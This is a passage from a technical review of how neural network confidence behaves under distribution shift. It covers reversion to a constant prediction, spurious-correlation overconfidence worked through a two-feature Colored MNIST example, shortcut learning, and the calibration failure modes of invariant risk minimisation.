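One layer of a network computes $\sigma(W\phi+b)$, where $\phi$ is the layer's input, $W$ its weights, $b$ its bias and $\sigma$ is now the activation function. Kang and colleagues measured the size of $W\phi$ in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 while they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. This size fell steadily in the later layers as the shift grew. The features of unfamiliar images also overlapped less with the directions the weights respond to most strongly, so less of the signal reached the next layer.

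If $W\phi$ shrinks to zero at some layer, the output depends only on the biases from that layer onward. The team computed this output and found that it closely matched the optimal constant. For example, a network trained on data where 30% of patients are ill might have a last-layer bias of $\log(0.3/0.7)=-0.85$. A scan with clear signs of disease adds 4 to the logit, which gives a probability of 0.96. If an unfamiliar scanner weakens the features so that they add only 1, the probability is 0.54. If they add nothing, it is 0.30, the proportion of ill patients in the training data.

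The same pattern appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet. It also appeared in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither, so the drift does not seem to depend on layers that rescale the features.

Kang and colleagues support this account with a theory for simplified ReLU networks, which have two classes, no biases and inputs of length at most 1. Training minimises the exponential loss by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They first show that a network that fits its training data well has large features, on average, for inputs from the same distribution. They then use earlier results showing that this kind of training brings the weight matrices of very deep and wide networks close to rank one, so each layer responds to little more than a single direction. If the features of shifted inputs have almost no component along that direction in even one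 layer, the final output is small, up to a term that depends on depth.

The team hypothesises that shifted inputs have such features, since training never optimises the network for those inputs, but the theorem does not prove this. To study the constant, they add a single bias at the end of the network. This bias is proportional to the sum of the labels ($+1$ or $-1$) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It gives the optimal constant only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

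### How both results can hold

The simplified networks in this theory also obey the scaling argument of Hein and colleagues. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output of a ReLU network, so one can write the logit for two classes as

$$f(x)=\|x\|\;f\!\left(\frac{x}{\|x\|}\right),$$

the length of the input times a value that depends only on its direction. Suppose that this value is 4 for a familiar direction and 0.2 for an unfamiliar one. At length 1, the confidences are 0.98 and 0.55, so the unfamiliar input gets the more cautious prediction. Multiplying the unfamiliar input by 50 raises its logit to 10 and its confidence to 0.99995. With biases the outcome is similar, because they matter most when the features are weak and hardly at all when the input is very large.

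Plots with one or two features are a poor guide to a model's confidence on images. A line has only two directions, so a point beyond the training data is always a scaled-up version of one inside it, whereas an image can be unfamiliar without any pixel being unusually bright. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) draw the same distinction in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. The inputs they treat as far from the training data are unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values, and they view a deep network as a filter for the features that separate its training classes. Images without these features tend to produce weaker activations, or unusual combinations of activations, in the final layer.

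If $z$ is the vector of final-layer activations and $w_i$ holds the weights of class $i$, the logit without its bias is

$$w_i\cdot z=\|w_i\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two vectors. Halving the length of $z$ has the same effect as doubling the temperature. The angles matter as well, and they depend on how training arranges the class weights. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three kinds of digit with the final weights frozen in various arrangements. All the networks were about 99.5% accurate on digits. Their confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing well only if the weights were evenly spread or free to train. Accuracy on the training distribution therefore says little about confidence outside it.

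Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also conclude that both results are correct in their settings, though they did not repeat Kang and colleagues' experiments. They say unbounded growth occurs only in regression networks without normalisation, partly because softmax outputs cannot exceed 1. That bound does not affect Hein and colleagues' theorem, which needs only that the confidence approaches 1.

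Their experiments extend the scaling argument to GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers. They trained 15 networks to compute $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and the outputs of 14 grew without limit in both directions. At $x=200$, one of these networks returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000 because its output had continued roughly in a straight line. A classifier whose logits did the same would approach full confidence.

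Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a layer's activations and divides them by their standard deviation. Multiplying a large input by ten multiplies both the activations and their standard deviation by about ten, so the normalised values hardly change. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. Some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit in these networks, but adding one layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output below a fixed bound for every input. In small experiments with one input variable, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation levelled off.

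A classifier can be highly confident even when its output is bounded. For example, a logit capped at 10 still allows a confidence of 0.99995. Ziomek and colleagues' theorem also does not establish whether the output levels off near the optimal constant.

### Exceptions to the drift

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions moved away from the constant. One involved adversarial inputs, which an attacker changes slightly to cause errors. On adversarial MNIST digits, the features in every layer were larger than on ordinary digits, and the predictions were further from the constant. The attack may work by aligning the features with the network's weights, which is the opposite of what happens with rotated digits.

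The other case was a network that estimates age from a photograph of a face. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding noisy pixels moved them away from it, towards higher ages. The team suggests that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Whether an unfamiliar input leads to cautious predictions thus depends on whether it activates the features the network uses.

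Measurements from 2026 also show how much the drift varies. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes ordinary networks as a baseline for its training method. The table gives the mean confidence of four of these networks and the confidence of the optimal constant.

| Training data | Test images from the same data | Images from another dataset | Noise images | Optimal constant |
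|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.5% | 58.8% (clothing) | 11.0% | about 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 97.0% | 77.9% (digits) | 92.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 98.0% | 84.2% (house numbers) | 85.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 83.0% | 48.3% (house numbers) | 92.2% | 1% |

On noise, the MNIST network is almost at the constant. The CIFAR-10 network has moved only a small part of the way towards it, and the CIFAR-100 network is more confident on noise than on its own test images. Confidence fell on the other datasets in all four rows, which agrees with the direction Kang and colleagues found. Their hypothesis describes a tendency, and these figures show that its size is hard to predict for a new network or a new kind of input.

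### Caution without calibration

Even when confidence falls as the hypothesis predicts, it may not fall as fast as accuracy. For example, a classifier for ten equally common classes might be 95% accurate and 95% confident on its training distribution, but 60% accurate and 80% confident under a moderate shift. Its predictions have moved closer to the constant, but it has gone from calibrated to overconfident by 20 percentage points. A model can also become underconfident if a shift weakens all the features equally and the biases are small, because its answers stay the same while its confidence drops.

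Kang and colleagues observed the drift toward the constant on sketches of ImageNet objects, among other shifts, but *Expectation Consistency Loss* reports an ECE above 55% on the same sketches. Although the two papers used different networks, their findings do not conflict, because distance to the constant is measured without the correct labels, which ECE requires.

A model that reverts fully to the label frequencies in its training data is calibrated only if those frequencies have not changed. A pneumonia network trained at Mount Sinai would revert to predicting a 34.2% risk, the prevalence at that hospital. Although cautious in that it does not depend on the scan, this prediction would overstate the risk almost thirtyfold at NIH, where the prevalence is 1.2%.

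When confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, it is more useful for ranking inputs by familiarity than as a probability of being correct. Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.99 on common benchmarks, where guessing would give 0.5. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 network had an AUC of 0.85 when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, but its mean confidence on those images was 80%, even though none of its ten classes was correct.

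Pearce and colleagues also examined why some unfamiliar images can't be detected from a network's confidence. Overlap, where the final layer represents an unfamiliar image much like a training image, accounted for more of these failures than extrapolation beyond the training features. Pretrained networks had less overlap. An image with a familiar but misleading cue can also cause overlap, and its features then do not shrink.

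## How spurious correlations produce confident errors

A network often becomes less confident on unfamiliar images because their features are weaker than those of its training images. But a spurious feature can be as strong at a new site as it was in training, with only its relation to the label changed, so nothing about the input lowers the network's confidence. An example with two binary features shows how large the calibration error can be, even for a model trained on unlimited data.

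### The two-feature example

Let the label $Y$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model's inputs are a shape $S$ and a colour $C$, each also 0 or 1. Shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in every environment, so it is invariant. Colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% of the time in the other, and 90% of the time in the test environment, so it is spurious. For a given label, the errors of shape and colour are independent. The two training environments are equally large, so colour disagrees with the label in 15% of the pooled training data.

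The example simplifies Colored MNIST, a benchmark that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made from handwritten digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured each image red or green with the error rates above. The example replaces the drawing of the digit with a single binary feature.

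With unlimited pooled data and log loss, ERM gives every combination of shape and colour its true label frequency in the pool. Bayes' rule supplies these frequencies. When the features agree, the probability that both are right is

$$\frac{0.75\times0.85}{0.75\times0.85+0.25\times0.15}=0.944.$$

When they conflict, the probability that colour is right is

$$\frac{0.85\times0.25}{0.85\times0.25+0.15\times0.75}=0.654.$$

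The model therefore always gives the answer that colour indicates, and shape only changes its confidence. The features agree in 67.5% of the pool, so mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, and the model is perfectly calibrated. Its log loss is 0.354, compared with 0.562 for the best model that uses only shape, so ERM selects the model that uses both features.

In the test environment, the features agree in 30% of cases. Both are right in 7.5% of all cases and both are wrong in 22.5%, so predictions made at a confidence of 0.944 have an accuracy of 0.25. The features conflict in the other 70% of cases, where the model follows colour. Conflicts in which colour is right make up only 2.5% of all cases, so predictions made at a confidence of 0.654 have an accuracy of 0.036. The table includes two other environments for comparison.

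| Colour disagrees with the label | Accuracy at confidence 0.944 | Accuracy at confidence 0.654 | Overall accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.983 | 0.864 | 0.95 | 0.865 | 0.085 |
| 15% (training pool) | 0.944 | 0.654 | 0.85 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.799 | 0.299 |
| 90% (test) | 0.250 | 0.036 | 0.10 | 0.741 | 0.641 |

The log loss at test is 1.38, about twice the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 0.5. Accuracy falls by 75 percentage points between the pool and the test environment, while mean confidence falls by 11. If colour is right with probability $c$, the accuracy is $c$ and the mean confidence is about $0.727+0.145c$. Confidence falls with $c$ only because the features agree less often when colour is less reliable.

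Overfitting does not cause this error, because the model has the exact label frequencies of the pool. More data from the same two environments would only bring a real model closer to this one. Even the rarer combinations of shape and colour each make up 16% of the pool, so a detector that examines one test input at a time has nothing unusual to flag. A large batch would reveal a change, since the share of inputs whose shape and colour agree drops from 67.5% to 30%, but this drop alone does not show that colour is the feature that changed.

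The model is most confident when shape and colour indicate the same answer. In the training pool, shape gives odds of 3 to 1 for that answer and colour independently gives about 5.7 to 1, so together they give about 17 to 1. At test, colour is evidence against the answer, with odds of 1 to 9, so the correct combined odds for it are 1 to 3. The model still gives it about 17 to 1 because it treats colour as confirming shape.

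Relying on a spurious feature can cause underconfidence as well as overconfidence. If colour disagrees with the label only 5% of the time, the same model is underconfident at both levels. The sign of the error depends on whether the feature has become less or more reliable than it was in the pool, which cannot be determined from the training data. The model already makes small calibration errors in opposite directions in the two training environments, and these cancel when the data are pooled.

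Real networks come close to this ideal model. Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM network was 87.4% accurate in the training environments and 17.1% accurate in the test environment, compared with 85% and 10% for the ideal model. No rule based on digit and colour can be expected to exceed 85% in training, so the network had probably memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. A network trained on grey versions of the images was 73.5% accurate in training and 73.0% accurate in the test environment. The team also plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's logit. For the ERM network, this frequency differed between environments at the same logit, so no single probability could be right for all of them.

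### Why networks use spurious features when better ones are available

In the two-feature example, colour carries information that shape lacks, so a model has to use colour to minimise training loss. In many image tasks, however, the object alone determines the label. The task in the Waterbirds benchmark is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the usual task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. The best possible model for the training distribution would ignore the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA.

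Networks trained by ERM use these features anyway. Researchers usually measure the effect by grouping the data by each combination of label and spurious feature, then reporting accuracy on the worst group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists ERM's average accuracy as 98.1% and its worst-group accuracy as 74.9% on Waterbirds, and 95.3% and 46.9% on CelebA. *HSFM* (2026) starts from earlier observations that a pretrained network's features can remain informative even when ERM performs poorly on the minority groups, so the poor performance may not be caused by a lack of useful features.

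One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions of the input before complicated ones. A patch of blue, for example, is easier to detect than the shape of a beak. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) concerns a theoretical case of this kind, in which the useful rule compares two inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a regression in which predicting from the invariant feature requires a coefficient of a million, while predicting from the spurious feature requires a very small one. With fewer examples than inputs, many solutions fit the data perfectly, and training methods that favour small weights select one that uses the spurious feature.

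In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and does not explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. They therefore study a linear model, in which neither feature is more complicated than the other. Labels are −1 or 1. One input always equals the label. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large and matches the label's sign 90% of the time in training but 10% at test. The remaining 298 inputs are random noise.

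A model trained on 1,000 examples for 50,000 passes with log loss reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed below 40% at test, even though one of its inputs was the correct label. It was about 90% accurate on new examples whose spurious input matched the label and about 30% accurate on the rest. The final training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so the low test accuracy was not due to a failure to minimise the training loss.

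This happens because training favours large margins. The margin of an example is its label times the model's output, so it is positive when the answer is right. These data are separable, so the weights keep growing during training, and their direction approaches that of the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Keeping the vector short favours using large inputs, because a small weight on a large input is enough to reach that margin.

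To see the size of the effect, suppose the shortcut fails on only 10 training examples and there are 10,000 noise inputs. Using the perfect input alone takes a weight of 1, so the squared length of the vector is 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut has a squared length of 0.01 and gives most examples a margin of 1, but gives the 10 exceptions a margin of −1. Each exception needs another 2, which the model can get from that example's own noise. The noise vectors are almost at right angles to one another and have a squared length of about 10,000. Adding $2/10{,}000$ of an exception's noise vector, multiplied by its label, to the weights raises its margin by 2 and hardly changes the others. For all 10 exceptions, this adds

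$$10\times\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}\right)^2\times 10{,}000=0.004$$

to the squared length. The total is about 0.014, far below the 1 needed for the perfect input. The shortest vector thus mostly follows the shortcut and memorises the exceptions.

This solution is also confident when it is wrong. When the shortcut fails on a new example, the model has no memorised noise to correct the error, so the example's margin stays near −1 while the training margins are 1. If training continues until the training margins are 20, the new example's margin is about −20, and the model gives the wrong label a probability within about two billionths of 1. The training loss does not reflect these errors because the model has fitted every training exception.

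Puli and colleagues prove that the shortest vector depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect input if the exceptions are few, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. The result can hold even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples. They also propose losses that stop decreasing once the margin passes some threshold, so that all examples end up with similar margins. In the linear task with fewer inputs than examples, only the perfect input can give exactly equal margins. On Waterbirds, one of these losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5%. The argument requires a feature that determines the label, so it does not apply to the two-feature example. Shape is wrong a quarter of the time there and cannot give every example the same positive margin.

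Extra parameters can make it easier for a network to memorise exceptions to a spurious correlation. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, weighting the examples so that each group contributed equally to the loss. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so using a small model does not prevent the problem under plain ERM.

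Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by counting the examples a model has to memorise. Suppose a flexible model must fit 1,000 examples from the two-feature pool. It has to memorise the 150 examples on which colour is wrong if it follows colour, and 250 if it follows shape. Memorising an example requires extra weight on its noise, so a preference for small weights favours colour. Giving the 150 examples a higher weight in the loss no longer helps once the model fits all of them, because in the linear case the weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same maximum-margin solution.

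They proved that a linear model's worst-group error is at least two thirds, with high probability, when the spurious feature is very precise, at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the correlation, and there are enough noise inputs. Simulations supported the explanation, as extra parameters stopped increasing the worst-group error when the groups were equally large or the spurious feature carried no information. They also discarded majority examples from CelebA until all groups were equally large, and a wide network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

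### Measured confidence where the correlation fails

Most of these experiments measure accuracy, and low accuracy on a group does not show how confident the model was. In the two-feature example, the ideal ERM predictor is wrong whenever colour disagrees with the label, with a mean confidence of 0.73. This is true even in the training pool, where the predictor is perfectly calibrated, because these cases cannot be identified without the label. Confident errors in a group defined by its label therefore do not prove that the model is miscalibrated on the whole population. The calibration error appears when the group's share of cases grows, in this example from 15% to 90%.

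Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, examined the confidence of ERM models on five datasets with known spurious correlations. The worst group in each had disproportionately many confident errors. On CelebA, the model was more likely to be wrong about members of the worst group when it was more confident. Accuracy still rose with confidence on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another and the spurious feature is negation words. Keeping only the more confident half of all predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second worst.

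One of the five datasets consists of chest X-rays of patients who may have fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and other devices. This cue fails, for example, for patients who have the condition but no device. Jones and colleagues note that these patients matter most clinically because they may be untreated and undiagnosed.

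More recent measurements on medical images provide similar but less direct evidence. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained two networks on nearly identical images, but gave one training set artificial shortcuts that matched the disease label perfectly. The network trained with shortcuts was more confident. Boland et al. call it overconfident, although high confidence is justified as long as the shortcut predicts the label perfectly. That confidence becomes a calibration error where the shortcut fails.

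In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a naturally occurring shortcut. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain as treatment. The team trained simple classifiers on the features of MedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images and reports, and compared their performance on patients with and without drains. The final classifier ranked patients fairly well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Its calibration curves showed overconfidence in both groups, with only marginally better calibration for patients with drains.

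This is weak evidence that the drains caused the overconfidence. The difference between the groups was small, and software generated the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung. The team inspected five images and found drains in three that were labelled as having none. Such mistakes mix the two groups and could hide a larger difference. Patients without drains may also have milder disease that is harder to see.

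Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, attribute much of the overconfidence under shift to fine visual detail, which networks use as a shortcut but which changes easily with weather, lighting or sensors. Their method removes fine detail from some of the training images. It reduced a version of the calibration error by 40% on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The method also changes the training updates to protect calibration on the original data, so the 40% doesn't measure how much of the error shortcuts cause.

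### Unknown objects on familiar backgrounds

A spurious feature can also make a model confident when none of the available answers is correct. Suppose an object in the two-feature example has a familiar colour but a shape that is uninformative about the label. If the shape does not move the model's prediction towards either label, colour alone yields a confidence of 0.85. The drift towards a constant prediction does not lower this confidence, because the colour feature is as strong as on any training example.

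Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested networks trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. They showed the networks land and water scenes, which belong to neither class, and unrelated images such as house numbers and indoor scenes. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

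The team then set a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary bird images and counted how many unknown images also passed. The table gives the results for a score computed from the logits. The first column is the share of training birds shown on their usual background. At 50%, the background is unrelated to the label.

| Birds on their usual background | Land and water scenes accepted | Unrelated images accepted |
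|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

A stronger correlation made both kinds of unknown image harder to reject. However, 60% of the scenes were not rejected even when there was no correlation to learn, so much of the failure comes from the familiar background. The results for scenes varied between the four training runs, with a standard deviation of 12 to 13 percentage points, so the rise from 60% to 74% is uncertain.

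Ordinary softmax confidence did about as badly. In the 70% setting, 74.7% of the scenes and 47.5% of the unrelated images passed. The gap was wider for CelebA networks trained to recognise grey hair, which in this version of the data was more common among the men. Bald men have no hair colour to recognise, but 83.7% of them passed, compared with 22.6% of unrelated images. The networks classified 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired.

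Ming and colleagues also tried scores based on a network's internal features instead of its output. One such score is the distance from an image's features to the centre of each training class. On Waterbirds, it accepted only 0.8% of unrelated images but 69.4% of the scenes.

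## Training for invariance across environments

In the two-feature example, colour is more reliable in one training environment than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. ERM cannot use this difference because it pools the data. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in the paper that introduced Colored MNIST. IRM keeps the data from each environment separate and uses such differences to determine which features a model may rely on.

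### The objective and its penalty

IRM splits a model into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it. The same classifier has to be the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. With log loss, the best classifier outputs the label frequency at each value of $\Phi$. The constraint therefore holds if this frequency is the same in all the training environments in which the value occurs. A model that satisfies it exactly is calibrated in each training environment separately.

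The constraint contains a minimisation problem of its own, which makes it hard to enforce for a network. Arjovsky and colleagues' practical version, IRMv1, replaces the classifier with a single number that multiplies the network's logit. It fixes this number at 1 and penalises the slope of the loss at that point:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

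The setting $\lambda=0$ gives ERM with equal weight on each environment, and larger values put more weight on invariance. If $z$ is the logit and $p=\sigma(z)$ the predicted probability, the slope under log loss is

$$\mathbb E_e\big[(p-Y)\,z\big],$$

the average of the prediction error times the logit. The loss is convex in the multiplier, so a slope of zero means that 1 is the best multiplier and no temperature scaling would lower the loss in that environment.

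For the ERM predictor of the two-feature example, the slope is −0.058 where colour gives the wrong label 10% of the time, because the predictor is underconfident there, and +0.058 where colour gives the wrong label 20% of the time. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, but IRMv1 squares them before adding them, so they don't cancel in the penalty. Each square is only about 0.0033, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 62 before the objective is lower for a predictor that uses only shape than for the ERM predictor.

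A zero IRMv1 penalty is necessary for calibration in every environment, but not sufficient. Suppose a model makes half its predictions at a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 85% of them, and makes the other half at 0.6 and is right on 87%. The penalty weights errors by the logit, which is larger at 0.9, so the small overconfidence there cancels the larger underconfidence at 0.6. The penalty is practically zero, but the ECE is 0.16. Calibration requires the average of $(p-Y)\,\eta(p)$ to be zero for every function $\eta$ of the prediction, whereas a zero IRMv1 penalty only guarantees this when $\eta$ is the logit.

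The penalty is also zero for a network that always outputs a logit of zero, whatever the labels are. In a hospital where 30% of patients are ill, such a network predicts a 50% chance of illness for every patient, which is 20 percentage points too high. Arjovsky and colleagues noticed this case and expected the ordinary loss term to rule it out.

### The invariant solution of the two-feature example

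In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) analysed the two-feature example, which they called "two-bit environments". They proved that only a constant 0.5 and the best shape-only predictor satisfy the exact IRM constraint. Any two environments with different colour error rates are enough to exclude all other predictors. IRM selects the shape-only predictor because it has the lower log loss (0.562 compared with 0.693).

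This predictor always has a confidence of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time, whether colour indicates the wrong label in 5%, 15% or 90% of cases. Its calibration error is therefore zero in all three environments, but accuracy on the training pool falls from 0.85 to 0.75. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how reliably colour predicts the label in use. The ERM predictor is more accurate when colour is right more than 75% of the time, and has lower log loss when colour is right more than about 70% of the time.

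Arjovsky and colleagues' IRMv1 network came fairly close to this solution on Colored MNIST. It was 70.8% accurate in training and 66.9% accurate in the test environment, where their ERM network reached 17.1%. The label frequency at a given logit also varied less across environments than it did for ERM, except at extreme logits, where the team suspected there were too few examples to estimate it. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that the team chose the IRMv1 settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. That accuracy cannot be measured for a hospital whose labels are not yet available.

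### When the penalty allows colour

IRMv1 succeeds in this example partly because shape is unreliable. Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates to 10% for shape and to 20% and 25% for colour in the two training environments, which makes shape the better feature in both. With squared loss and a very large $\lambda$, IRMv1 then relies on colour more than ERM does.

The algebra is short. Let the labels be −1 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the error rate of shape. The model's output in the direction of shape's answer is $a$ when colour agrees with shape and $b$ when it conflicts. For each environment, the zero-penalty condition is an equation in $a$ and $b$ that depends linearly on the colour error rate. Subtracting the equations for two environments leaves

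$$(a-b)\big[(1-2\alpha)(a+b)-1\big]=0.$$

One way to satisfy this is $a=b$, which means ignoring colour. The other is $a+b=1/(1-2\alpha)$, where the model uses colour but still has no penalty. The second option and the remaining equation can both hold only if $\alpha$ is below 0.1464 or above 0.8536. They have no solutions at $\alpha=0.25$ and two at $\alpha=0.1$, one of which has a lower training loss than the shape-only predictor.

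The table reports results after converting the outputs to probabilities and applying them in a test environment where colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time. The losses use Kamath and colleagues' scale, on which a constant forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.50.

| Predictor | Confidence when features agree | Confidence when they conflict | Squared loss at test | ECE at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
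| ERM | 0.969 | 0.723 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.978 | 0.647 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Shape only | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.18 | 0 |

All three predictors predict the label that shape indicates and are 90% accurate, but they differ in calibration alone. At test, shape is right in half of the cases where shape and colour agree and in 99% of the cases where they conflict, so the models that use colour are overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

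More training environments do not help here, because each one adds an equation that the same solutions already satisfy. IRMv1 still selects the predictor that uses colour as long as colour gives the wrong label less than 28% of the time in every training environment. A similar failure occurs with log loss when shape gives the wrong label 5% of the time and colour does so 10% or 20% of the time, depending on the environment. A penalty on calibration error excludes these solutions because it measures the error at each level of confidence.

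The failure was milder in Kamath and colleagues' experiments with real networks. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in test loss on the original Colored MNIST, and the two did about equally well when the digit's shape indicated the wrong label 10% of the time.

Finite samples cause a different problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRMv1 works and changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might. After this change, only the constant prediction satisfied the zero-penalty condition. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) reports an IRMv1 run on Colored MNIST with a loss of 0.69 in both training and test, the same as a constant forecast of 0.5. ERM's loss was 0.36 in training and 1.44 at test. The collapsed network is calibrated in every environment and has less than half of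 ERM's test loss, but it gives every image the same forecast.

Even a perfectly invariant predictor may lose sharpness outside its training environments. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two features, each of which gives calibrated predictions in every environment. One is informative in most training cases but rarely informative in some other environments. IRM selects this feature because it gives a lower training loss. In those other environments, its predictions stay calibrated but move towards 0.5.

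### Too few environments, or too little overlap

Real images have far more than two features, and the number of environments needed may grow with the number of features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with Gaussian features. Some have a fixed relation to the label, and the other $d_e$, the environmental features, have averages that change between environments. If the input is a linear function of these features and the data are unlimited, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more than $d_e$ training environments.

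With fewer environments, some combination of unstable features can look stable by coincidence. Suppose two environmental features each have variance 1. For positive labels, their averages are 1 and 3 in the first environment, and 3 and 1 in the second. For negative labels, the signs are reversed. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 for positive labels in both environments, so the best weight on the sum is the same in both and the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. A classifier that uses the sum is calibrated in both training environments. At a site where the averages for positive labels are −1 and −3, it gives high confidence to the wrong label in nearly every case. The sum would have failed the constraint if the training data had included a third environment with averages of 1 and 1.

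Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, when inputs depend non-linearly on the features, a predictor can appear invariant on the training data but not be invariant elsewhere. Their example uses only the invariant features for inputs close to the training environments, and all the features everywhere else. On the training data it is nearly identical to the invariant predictor, and its penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input. The share of training inputs on which it could differ from the invariant predictor shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental features, $d_e$. For 1,000 such features and a moderate distance, their bound on this share is about 3 in 100 trillion.

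The theorem shows that the objective cannot exclude such a solution, but it does not show that training would find one. The result also depends on environments that hardly overlap. In the two-feature example, by contrast, every combination of shape and colour is common in every environment, so a model cannot treat the test environment as a special case. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument from related work that IRM can improve on ERM only when the environments overlap substantially.

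Chest X-rays from different hospitals may overlap very little, since a network can identify the source hospital almost perfectly. A model that identifies the hospital can output the correct probability for each hospital's patients and so be calibrated at every hospital. Its IRMv1 penalty is then zero, and its training loss is lower than that of a model that ignores the hospital. Where disease prevalence differs between hospitals, a strict invariance constraint would rule out even a real sign of disease, such as a shadow on the lung.

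### Comparisons with well-tuned ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four people who proposed IRM, later tested it and similar methods under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets, nine training methods and three ways of choosing a model's settings. When they implemented ERM carefully, its performance was state of the art across all the datasets. They also argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. This matters especially for IRMv1, because its results depend heavily on $\lambda$ and there is no established rule for setting it.

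Several improved versions of IRM followed, but Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) write in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* that no approximation to IRM generally surpasses well-tuned ERM in out-of-distribution accuracy. The failure in Kamath and colleagues' example shows why accuracy alone is not enough to judge these methods, so Yoshida and Naganuma measured calibration.

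### How well calibrated the IRM variants are

They compared ERM with IRMv1 and four of its successors:

- **IB-IRM** adds an "information bottleneck", a penalty on the variance of the features that the network extracts.
- **BIRM** averages the IRMv1 penalty over several random samples of the network's parameters, to reduce overfitting to small environments.
- **IRM Game** fits a separate classifier for each environment and predicts with their average.
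- **PAIR** looks for a balance between the average loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the variance of the loss across environments.

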